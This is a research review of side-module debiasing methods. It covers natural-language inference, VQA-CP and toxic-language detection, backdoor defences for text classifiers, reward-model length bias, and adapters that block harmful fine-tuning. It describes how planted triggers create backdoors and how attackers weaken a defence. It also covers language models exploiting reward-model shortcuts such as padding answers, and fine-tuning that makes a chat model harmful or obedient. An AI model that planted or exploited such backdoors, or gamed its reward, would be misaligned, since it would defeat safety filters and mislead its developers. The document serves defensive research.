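The last column needs more caution than the others because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, using test scores. They did this because no separate data with a similar shift existed, and they call it an important caveat. Mahabadi and colleagues give some idea of how much such tuning can add. They weighted each example by $(1 - b_y)^\gamma$, a generalisation of the reweighting baseline, and reached 69.26% on HANS with the default $\gamma = 2$. Choosing the best of five values of $\gamma$ on the test set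 raised this to 71.95%.

The penalty's gains on SQuAD and the questions about places are several times larger than that, so I doubt luck in tuning explains them. Choosing $\lambda$ is a more practical problem, which the product avoids because it has no such setting. The chosen values ran from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on SQuAD, and a developer without test data where the shortcut fails has no obvious way to pick a value from that range.

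The SQuAD result also depends on knowing how the test was built. The distractor sentences never repeat the question's numbers or pronouns, so the module in the table ignores those words. With a module that includes them, the penalised version's score fell from 51.84 to 48.30, and the product's from 47.17 to 44.41.

### Why reweighting won on HANS

HANS contains both entailments and non-entailments, so it can detect a main model that leans too far against the shortcut. These are the accuracies for each class, averaged over the three kinds of sentence pair in HANS:

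| Training | Entailment | Non-entailment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 |
| Reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Product | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.0 |
| With penalty | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.2 |

Ordinary training produced a model that called almost everything an entailment. The product did the most to correct this, but the resulting model also rejected about a third of the true entailments. Reweighting scored best overall because it better balanced rejecting false entailments with accepting true ones. Learned-mixin hardly changed the model's behaviour.

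The gap between reweighting and the product is small, and Clark and colleagues noticed that scores varied a lot between runs. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) repeated the comparison with BERT in *Mind the Trade-off* and got 69.2% for the product and 64.9% for learned-mixin, with standard deviations of about 2.5 points. So it is unclear whether reweighting or the product scores higher, but learned-mixin scored lower than the product in both studies.

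Mahabadi and colleagues also found that the product of experts helps, raising BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 66.3%. The gain was larger on fact-checking, where a classifier can often guess whether a claim is true from its wording alone. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on a test set that balances the wording between true and false claims, and from 86.0% to 86.5% on ordinary data. On SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.2%.

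He et al. report F1 scores for each class of HANS. For non-entailments, BERT trained alone scored 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9 on the three kinds of sentence pair. With a module built from word-overlap features, it scored 70.9, 41.2 and 61.0, and its scores on entailments also rose. Over-correction is therefore not inevitable, but it is unclear why their version avoided it.

They also tested a shortcut whose exact form the developer doesn't know. They put the name of a label in front of each hypothesis and used a module that read the whole hypothesis. When the added label was correct in 90% of training examples and random in the rest, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data with random labels, while the product lost at most about 5. If the added label is correct in every training example, the method fails completely because the module predicts every training label and the main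 model receives no gradient.

The module has to cover the right shortcut. Mahabadi and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only module, which helps against suspicious wording, left accuracy on HANS at 60.4%, slightly below ordinary training. Adding a second module for word overlap to the product raised HANS accuracy to 68.0% and kept most of the gain against suspicious wording.

The gate is most useful when the module is badly calibrated. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT on SQuAD questions whose answers all come after the nearest word shared with the question, then tested it on answers that come just before such a word. Ordinary training scored 71.6. With a crude hand-written rule as the module, the product scored 25.2 and learned-mixin 72.4. With a trained module that saw only which words the passage and question had in common, the product scored 81.4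 and learned-mixin 82.7. The gate protected the main model from a bad module, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came from replacing that module.

### The cost on ordinary data

A debiased model usually does worse on data where the shortcut works, though for BERT the loss is often small. In He and colleagues' experiments, the word-overlap module lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data from 84.5% to 81.7%, and that of their simpler model, which ignores word order, from 72.2% to 58.8%.

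Utama and colleagues argue that much of this loss is avoidable. With a hypothesis-only module, learned-mixin lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 80.5%. They instead train the main model on every example, with less confident targets where the module is right. To make these targets, they train an ordinary copy of the main model as a teacher, raise its probabilities to the power $1 - b_y$, where $b_y$ is the module's probability for the correct label, and rescale them. If $b_y$ is 0.90, teacher probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With a word-overlap module, this method scored 69.1% on HANS, about the same as the product, and kept accuracy on MNLI at 84.3%.

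The main model can still represent the shortcut even when it behaves better on these tests. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a separate predictor could extract the shortcut from a model's internal representations. The more strongly training had pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the more of the shortcut the predictor could extract. This makes sense, since a model has to detect a shortcut in order to correct for it. The result suggests that later fine-tuning could fairly easily make the model rely on the shortcut again, though that would need its own test.

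### The dispute over VQA-CP

Learned-mixin's largest gain on a natural shortcut was on VQA-CP, and this is also its most disputed result. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that answer frequencies in VQA-CP's training and test sets are roughly inverted. For example, a type of question usually answered "yes" in training is usually answered "no" in the test. A model can therefore score well by preferring answers that were rare in training, without looking at the image.

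They demonstrated this with a method that answers at random, choosing each answer with a probability inversely proportional to how common it was in training for that type of question. Here it is beside the published results for learned-mixin:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Learned-mixin | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 |
| With penalty | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |
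| Inverted random guessing | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |

Random guessing beats learned-mixin on yes-or-no and number questions. On the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, learned-mixin gained 1.6 points, or 3.0 with the penalty. I think these gains are a much better estimate of its real benefit than the headline gain of 9.5 or 12.9 points.

The criticism probably extends beyond VQA-CP. A main model that predicts against the shortcut gets an undeserved advantage on any test where the shortcut is usually wrong. That describes Adversarial SQuAD, where the sentence most like the question is a decoy, and TriviaQA-CP, where the correct answers are of a kind that never appeared in training. The penalty helped most on these tests and on VQA-CP's number questions. It did worse than the plain product on HANS, where over-correction lowers accuracy. We would expect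 this pattern if the penalty makes the main model over-correct, although nobody has tested that directly. Over-correction can't explain everything, because the plain product also over-corrects on HANS but gained almost nothing on VQA-CP.

Teney and colleagues also criticise researchers for using the VQA-CP test set to choose settings, as Clark's group did for the penalty. Their other criticism is that researchers usually measured performance on ordinary data by retraining the model on the original dataset, VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, which hides how much accuracy is lost. When Teney's group trained a simple debiasing method of their own on VQA-CP, accuracy on held-out data of the same kind fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. After retraining on VQA v2, the measured drop was only from 59.9% to 57.2%.

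Later tests avoided the inverted answers. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021), for example, kept the ordinary VQA v2 training set and collected 63,298 validation questions on which a large set of automatically discovered shortcuts all give the wrong answer. It reports that learned-mixin with the penalty raised accuracy on these questions only from 33.9% to 34.3%, and lowered accuracy on the whole validation set from 63.5% to 61.2%. The method did poorly partly because the module receives only the question type, while about 90% of the discovered shortcuts combine words in the question with objects in the image.

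*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) reports results that are harder to excuse. It tests models on questions whose correct answers are rare for that kind of question, which is the weakness a question-type module should address. Accuracy on these questions was 42.1% for the main model alone, 32.2% with learned-mixin and 30.8% with the product. Accuracy on common answers fell by a similar amount. The module may have stored answer frequencies for very narrow groups of questions, and so predicted so many training answers correctly that the main model had too little left to learn from.

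### When the labels are wrong

Toxic-language data is closer to the fine-tuning problem than most of these datasets, because some of its labels are wrong. Annotators often mark harmless tweets as toxic because they contain swear words or are written in African American English. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied learned-mixin to this problem with RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT.

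With a module given only the swear words in each tweet, the classifier called 43.7% of harmless tweets containing swear words toxic, down from 64.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, but the test labels contain some of the same mistakes, so part of that loss may not be real. With a module given only the estimated dialect, the false-positive rate on tweets in African American English fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

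Zhou and colleagues then tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite the tweets in the dialect white Americans typically use, and changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 labels. An ordinary classifier trained on the corrected data had a false-positive rate of 12.7%, lower than learned-mixin achieved with the original labels.

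## Side modules against planted backdoors and reward-model shortcuts

Annotators mislabelled tweets in the toxic-language data by mistake, but in a backdoor attack someone mislabels training examples on purpose. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to a few percent of the examples and changes their labels to a chosen target label. A classifier trained on this data behaves normally on inputs without the trigger and predicts the target label on inputs with it. If the classifier is a hate-speech filter, the attacker can get any post past it by adding the trigger.

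A backdoor is a shortcut that someone planted, so debiasing methods are an obvious defence. Two numbers measure how well a defence works. The attack success rate is how often the classifier assigns the target label to test examples containing the trigger, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test data.

### The honeypot

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) looked for a part of the network that carries enough information to recognise a trigger but not enough to do the real task. They froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. Classifiers on the lowest layers fitted the poisoned examples within about 300 steps but did badly on clean ones. Those layers mostly represent words and phrases, while judging whether a film review is positive depends more on the meaning of the whole sentence.

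Their side module, the honeypot, is therefore a one-layer classifier that receives only the output of RoBERTa's first layer. Its loss also gives more weight to examples it already classifies well. If $f$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label, the loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by $\sqrt{f}$, so the multiplier is three times as large at $f = 0.9$ as at $f = 0.1$.

The honeypot trains alone for one pass through the data, and then both models train together. Tang and colleagues don't add its logits to the main model's. Instead, they use it to decide which examples the main model learns from, by computing

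$$W(x) = \frac{\text{honeypot's loss on } x}{\text{main model's recent average loss}}$$

and effectively skipping any example where $W$ is below 0.1. If the main model's average loss is 0.5, an example to which the honeypot gives a probability of 0.99 has $W = 0.02$, and the main model skips it. At a probability of 0.6, $W$ is about 1 and the example stays. Deleting examples was very costly when He and colleagues tried it on natural language inference, but here the honeypot is confident mainly about the poisoned 5% of the data.

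These are the results for RoBERTa on film reviews, in percent:

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | With honeypot | Clean accuracy, no defence | With honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100.0 | 6.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 7.7 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Biblical style | 100.0 | 20.9 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Fixed sentence structure | 100.0 | 22.9 | 94.5 | 93.3 |

An attacker who knows about the honeypot can make the trigger harder for it to learn, for example by poisoning fewer examples or leaving half of them correctly labelled. When Tang and colleagues combined several such tactics, the attack succeeded 24.9% of the time with the defence and 91.2% without it.

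The honeypot has to learn the trigger before the main model does. When the honeypot was trained on its own for 200 steps, the attack still succeeded every time, but with 400 steps the success rate fell to 8.6%. Skipping poisoned examples later presumably doesn't undo what the main model has already learned from them.

Restricting what the honeypot receives also proved important. Tang and colleagues found that pretrained language models, whose upper layers already contain much of what the real task needs, learn that task faster than they learn backdoors. Some defences for image classifiers assume the reverse. When the team adapted one of these defences to text, fewer than 20% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

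### Denoised product of experts

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the product of experts more directly. Its side module receives the whole text but consists of only the first few layers of a pretrained model, which limits how much of the real task it can learn. The paper uses the usual formula but multiplies the module's log-probabilities by a constant, $\beta$, to set the module's influence.

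"Denoised" in the name refers to the false labels on poisoned examples. Anything the main model still learns from these labels is wrong, which isn't the case with an ordinary shortcut. Liu and colleagues therefore tried four standard techniques for training on unreliable labels. One, R-Drop, runs the main model twice on each example, with different units randomly switched off each time, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions.

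Liu and colleagues also had to choose $\beta$ without any examples known to be poisoned. Clark and colleagues had a similar problem with the learned-mixin penalty and used test data to set it. Liu and colleagues instead treat training examples as probably poisoned if the module is almost certain on them and the main model gives the label a low probability. A good $\beta$ makes the main model disagree with those labels while staying accurate on examples that look clean. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, point out that if the data contains several triggers and the module has learned only one, the suspicious examples will all contain that one, and the defence will look better than it is.

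The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for BERT on film reviews. The last column is for a model trained without poisoned examples.

| Trigger | No defence | Plain product | Product with R-Drop | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 97.8 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| Inserted sentence | 99.8 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| Fixed sentence structure | 95.8 | 29.1 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
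| All three mixed | 96.8 | 28.4 | 12.7 | 20.6 |

Even a model that has never seen the backdoor assigns 11% to 25% of these reviews to the target label, because it makes ordinary mistakes and the trigger changes the text. The product with R-Drop has a lower rate than this in every row, so it seems to have removed essentially all of the backdoor. The honeypot's rates of 21% and 23% on the harder triggers may also be mostly ordinary mistakes, though Tang and colleagues give no such baseline.

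Clean accuracy on the film reviews stayed within a point of the undefended model's. On news articles with four possible topics, the plain product lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the best of the four denoising techniques recovered nearly all of that loss. On Llama-2-7B, the method cut the success rate of the mixed attack from 91.9% to 16.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.9%. All of these tests used classification tasks.

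### What joint training changes

All of these modules train alongside the main model. In the product used by Liu and colleagues, both models receive the same error, apart from the constant $\beta$, and each stops learning once the other has removed that error. Suppose there are two classes and the trigger gives the target label a logit of 4 in the combined model, a probability of 98%. If both models learned the trigger at the same speed, each would contribute 2, and the main model alone would still give the target label a probability of 88%. The method works only to the extent that the module learns the trigger faster than the main model. A frozen module doesn't depend on learning speed in this way, because its whole contribution is present from the first step.

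Joint training has the advantage that the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the shallow module learns it from the poisoned data. The honeypot falls between joint training and training the side module in advance. It starts training before the main model and has its own loss, so what the main model learns doesn't reduce the honeypot's error.

Graf and colleagues come closer to using a pre-learned module. They first train several small modules, each to recognise one kind of trigger that the defender has chosen, such as rare words or a literary style. A trained gate then mixes the modules' predictions, much as learned-mixin's gate scales a single module. They still update the modules and gate along with the main model, because the attacker's trigger will differ from the ones used to train the modules.

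The threat now extends to adapters that people share online. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, and studies how to detect one from the adapter's behaviour and weights. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes a defence against adapters that already contain a backdoor. Both papers concern users who download a finished adapter, whereas the side-module methods require control over training.

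### Length bias in reward models

A reward model scores answers to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, then use its scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. People often prefer longer answers, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model learns to pad its answers. A shortcut like this does more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

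Let $d$ be the main reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let $s$ be the same difference for a side module. Adding the two scores gives the two-class product of experts again, so the gradient with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d + s) - 1$.

Suppose the main model still scores both answers equally ($d = 0$) and the module scores the longer answer higher by 2. The gradient is −0.12 if the person preferred the longer answer and −0.88 if they preferred the shorter one. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the person preferred the shorter answer.

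In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter module, which they discarded before reinforcement learning. To keep the module from learning what makes an answer good, they gave it a higher learning rate and added random noise to its representation of each token, which blurs the meaning but leaves the length intact. Their formula takes the logarithm of each model's score, which can't be right as written because some of their scores are negative, so it is unclear exactly how they combined the two scores.

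The clearest effect was on a language model based on Alpaca. Its answers had an average length of 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 after training with an ordinary reward model and 586 after training with the debiased one. If the added length is the unwanted behaviour, suppression is 103/176, or 0.59. The same calculation gives about 0.5 to 0.7 for the other models and datasets tested. Human judges preferred the answers produced after debiased training to those produced after ordinary training 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 59.6%. Shen and colleagues say the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

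The noise may not have stopped the module from learning the real task. Across the module sizes tested, its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was always within a percentage point of the main model's. At 7.1 billion parameters, the module scored 66.7% and the main model 67.5%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time on a closely related dataset, so the largest module must have learned a good deal besides length.

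### ODIN

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replaced the separate module with a second output on the same network. One output, or head, is for quality and the other is for length, and the ranking loss uses their sum. Both heads receive the same internal features, so a limit on size or input can't separate them. Instead, an extra loss term does so directly:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

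Here $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the two heads' scores and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. Another term pushes the two heads to use different directions in the features. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary reward model. When answers averaged at least 210 tokens, language models trained with ODIN scored better with GPT-4 as judge than ordinarily trained ones whose answers were the same length.

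Length bias can remain even when the correlation between score and length is near zero. When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Across all pairs, ODIN chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, the ordinary reward model about 78% and people 66%. One explanation is that the correlation mixes answers to different prompts, so it can be zero overall while longer answers to the same prompt still score higher.

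Zhao and colleagues use a module whose only input is length, so it can't learn anything else. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fit the module to its scores. After that, they alternate between the two, keeping one fixed while the other trains. The module fits the reward model's current length bias for eight steps, then the reward model learns from human preferences for eight steps while a penalty reduces its correlation with the module. The module never contributes to a prediction, so this is not a product of experts.

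The comparison of the methods used reward models built from Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two columns. The corresponding figure for people is 58%.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 65 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 63 |
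| Length-only module | 73.6 | 65.7 | 57 |

They then had each reward model pick the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The length-corrected win rate was 68.3% with the ordinary reward model, 71.4% with ODIN and 72.6% with the length-only module. On a second base model, Gemma2-9B, ODIN gained only half a point, while the length-only module gained nearly four.

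### Other shortcuts after length

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one shortcut can push a language model towards another. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. They used a simple penalty instead of a side module, but a module that covers only length could also push the model towards another shortcut.

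They also prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere or went too far. Telling them apart requires optimising a language model against the corrected reward and measuring what else changes. The published results for the 30 methods they surveyed are not enough to establish that any of them succeeded in this sense. They consider the methods from Shen's and Chen's groups among the more promising because both improved the resulting language models, but neither group measured side effects such as overconfidence or flattery.

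Other groups have had mixed results with ODIN. Lamparth and colleagues describe two re-implementations that showed no advantage over an ordinary reward model. One compared answers of different lengths. In the other, the trained model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, so that attempt may have failed. One of the two groups, Bu and colleagues, proposed a variant in 2025 that keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. This makes sense when a user asks for a detailed answer, but it means the module is no longer removed.

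Some newer work uses no side module. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons in a trained reward model to counter five kinds of bias at once, without retraining.

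## Frozen adapters in language models

Most modules used against backdoors and reward-model shortcuts were trained alongside the main model. In 2023, researchers at Fudan University instead used a frozen LoRA adapter while fine-tuning a chat model on data that mixed harmful examples with useful ones. Riché and colleagues made the test harder in 2026 by using data in which every answer shows both the wanted and unwanted behaviour.

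### Security vectors

Companies that let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model risk losing the safety training. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, proposed to prevent this with a side module that they call a security vector. They trained this LoRA adapter on only 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs from a collection of people's attempts to provoke language models into harmful answers.

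The training had two stages. In the first, the network stayed fixed while the adapter made 30 passes over the 100 pairs. The second stage was a two-level optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\min_{\theta_s} L\big(f(X;\theta,\theta_s),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's own weights, $\theta_s$ for the adapter's, and $L$ for the usual loss on the harmful answers $Y$. Training repeats a cycle of several adapter steps followed by one network step, all to reduce the same loss.

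The second, two-level stage is there because fine-tuning in this method changes the whole network, and an adapter fitted only to the original weights might stop producing harmful answers once those weights change. In this stage, trial steps change the network's weights, and the adapter has to fit the harmful data on each changed network. These steps also make the network itself more harmful, so the developer presumably discards them and starts the real fine-tuning from the safe model.

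Zhou and colleagues then kept the adapter attached and frozen while they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. The training data contained 10, 100 or 1,000 new harmful examples from the same collection. In some runs they added a harmless task, which was to memorise the details of 100 invented people and recite them in a fixed format. GPT-3.5 rated the model's answers to three sets of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

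| Training data | Harmfulness rate, no adapter | With adapter | Profiles recited correctly, no adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% | – | – |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% | – | – |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% | – | – |
| Profiles only | 4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Profiles and 100 harmful examples | 28% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% | 97% | 100% |

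The rate counts only answers with the top score, but the average ratings show that it does not hide many answers rated 4. After 1,000 harmful examples, the average was 4.09 without the adapter and 1.06 with it, compared with 1.02 for the original model. Zhou and colleagues also trained for more passes when the adapter was attached, to give the model more opportunity to learn the harmful behaviour. In the last row of the table, suppression and retention are both 1.

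The adapter also worked on training data quite unlike its own. Ten examples in another dataset contain nothing harmful but teach the model that it is "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. Ordinary fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate to 60%, but with the adapter it stayed at 0%. The model trained with the adapter still learned the new identity. When asked how to start shoplifting, it called itself AOA and refused to help.

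Training on harmful data made the model worse at maths, even with the adapter. The original model solved 22.2% of a set of school maths problems. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, it solved 19.6% without the adapter and 20.5% with it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model learned something else from the harmful data, or that so many training steps damaged its reasoning.

The evidence on retention is weaker than the perfect scores suggest. The test reuses the profile questions from training, so it measures memorisation. More importantly, the harmful answers and the profiles are in separate examples. A module that predicts harmful answers should not also predict an invented person's age and occupation, so the model can still learn the profiles. A developer with such data could also try to filter out the harmful examples.

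### A weaker result without the two-level stage

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, built their own version of security vectors to compare with a different defence. They left out the two-level stage because the original paper didn't give enough detail to reproduce it. They trained the adapter with a single pass over 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset. They then froze the adapter and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful pairs from the same dataset.

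The table gives the average harmfulness of the resulting models' answers, scored from 0 to 1 by a trained classifier. The original model scores 0.05. The last column applies the suppression formula to these scores.

| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No adapter | With adapter | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
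| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The adapter works almost as well as in the original experiments at the lowest learning rate, but hardly helps at the highest rate with 10,000 examples. A second test used 351 examples of toxic text. At the highest learning rate, the toxicity score was 0.71 without the adapter and 0.35 with it, compared with 0.24 for the original model.

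Rosati and colleagues used the same examples to train the adapter and to fine-tune the model, so a data mismatch can't explain the failure on harmful questions. The missing two-level stage is a plausible cause, since it was meant to keep the adapter effective as the network changes, and higher learning rates change the network more. But the two experiments also differ in how long the adapter trained, in the optimiser and in the data. Zhou and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes in follow-up tests, and also found a learning rate at which the adapter became less effective. They didn't test an adapter trained without the two-level stage, so it is unknown how much that stage contributes.

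### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues train the side module in a single stage, without the two-level optimisation. Their main model is itself an adapter, so the weights under the side module never change. But the main adapter still changes the activations that reach the side module in later layers.

The comparison of methods covers nine setups and five model families. Each setup pairs a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and the training answers show both.

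| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic prose |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terminology | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from reckless sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising a product | Misalignment from reckless sports advice |
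| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, base version | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken opinions, and a base model is one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Writing in capitals is the unwanted trait in one setup and the wanted trait in two others. This is a useful check because a method that stopped models from learning conspicuous habits in general would do well in the first setup and badly in the other two.

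The side module's examples and the task examples come from different collections, so the module has to reduce the error on text unlike its training data. This is a more realistic test than the one Rosati's group ran. Separate tests with matched collections gave about the same suppression.

### The French sports setup

The researchers used Qwen3-32B to rewrite the UltraChat answers for the side module, generating up to twice as many examples as they needed. They dropped refusals, answers that contained remarks about being a revision, and answers in which the trait was weak. If too many examples remained, they kept the highest-scoring ones. They filtered the French sports answers and the harmless French comparison set in much the same way.

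Both adapters trained with the same learning rate. The researchers then tested the main model alone, using the same neutral instruction as in training, "You are a helpful assistant." They compared it with a model trained using an inoculation prompt that asked for dangerous sports advice, which they removed for the test. The model trained with the side module was less harmful than the one trained with the prompt, and it used French about as much.

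### Comparison with other training methods

All the methods in the comparison intervene only during training:

- **Inoculation prompts** put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) attributes their effect to the same mechanism as the frozen module's, namely that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model.
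- **Preventative steering** adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The vector points from answers without the unwanted trait towards answers with it.
- **Concept ablation fine-tuning** does the reverse. It finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted trait and removes them while the model trains, so that the main adapter learns without using them.
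- **KL regularisation** penalises the model for changing its predictions on neutral text.

Averaged over the nine setups, the inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait best. It retained less of the wanted trait than preventative steering and concept ablation did, and it did not consistently retain more than inoculation prompts. KL regularisation can't easily suppress one trait and retain the other, because both change the model's predictions and the penalty applies equally to all such changes.

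The size of the adapter's advantage is very uncertain. Riché and colleagues report wide 95% confidence intervals and say they can't confidently conclude how much their methods improve on inoculation prompts or preventative steering. Wide intervals are hard to avoid with only nine setups. For example, if a method's suppression score had a standard deviation of 0.3 across setups, the average of nine would have an uncertainty of about ±0.2.

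The intervals for individual setups are probably too narrow. In the misalignment setups, they are calculated as if all 480 answers were independent, although there are ten answers to each of 48 questions. They also don't include the variation between training runs.

The choice of setups and settings also affects the averages. The researchers included three of the nine setups (the cipher, hate speech and the base model) because inoculation prompts were likely to work poorly in them, which lowers the prompts' average. This probably lowers the average for preventative steering too, because the researchers derive its vector from prompted answers. Other choices helped the alternatives. Prompts and steering were each scored on the best of three attempts in the four misalignment setups, and KL regularisation on the best of three strengths in every setup. The researchers tuned each setup's training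 settings by hand, but neither of their criteria, that ordinary fine-tuning should teach both traits and that all methods should produce coherent answers, directly favours the adapter.

An earlier version of the paper compares the adapter with prompts in more detail, across twelve setups. The adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than the prompt in ten and about equally in the other two. In three of the five misalignment setups, the adapter also preserved less of the wanted trait than the prompt did. The researchers place both methods on a similar trade-off curve in those three setups, where stronger suppression means losing more of the wanted trait.

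### Trouble with retention

A later experiment, in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), had a worse result. The data again consisted of reckless sports advice, but the wanted trait was adding historical background. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three newer models of about 30 billion parameters, with three training runs each. The inoculation adapter erased the wanted trait and left more of the reckless advice in place than a method called stratified inoculation prompting did.

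The two experiments differ in several ways, so the reason isn't clear. Historical background may be harder to separate from the content of the advice than French is. The first few words of an answer largely settle its language, whereas the model can add more history at any point.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes stratified inoculation prompting, which needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The method repeats these examples until they fill a quarter of the training positions and gives them varied ordinary prompts, while the mixed examples keep the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that a model trained with the inoculation prompt on every example never sees the wanted trait under ordinary conditions. In one comparison, they changed only the prompt on the clean examples,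 which were 5% of the total, from the inoculation prompt to an ordinary one. On average, the model then showed more of the wanted trait and less of the unwanted one.

A main adapter that trains only with a side module attached has the same problem, and the same remedy might work. Riché and colleagues suggest switching the side module off for examples that don't need it. That requires some clean examples, but the French sports setup assumes the developer has none.

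The adapter method may also be harder to get working than it appears from the published averages. Daniel Tan, who first proposed inoculation adapters, got no positive results in his preliminary explorations, which the researchers left out of the paper. Without details of what Tan tried, readers cannot tell whether the training settings, the traits or something more basic caused those attempts to fail.

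### French learned through a cipher

The cipher setup tests whether a side module can keep a new skill out of the main model. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by seven places, the second by eight, the third by nine, and so on, restarting at seven for each word. The French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". Llama-3.1-70B can't do this reliably on request, so an inoculation prompt that describes the cipher can elicit little of the behaviour.

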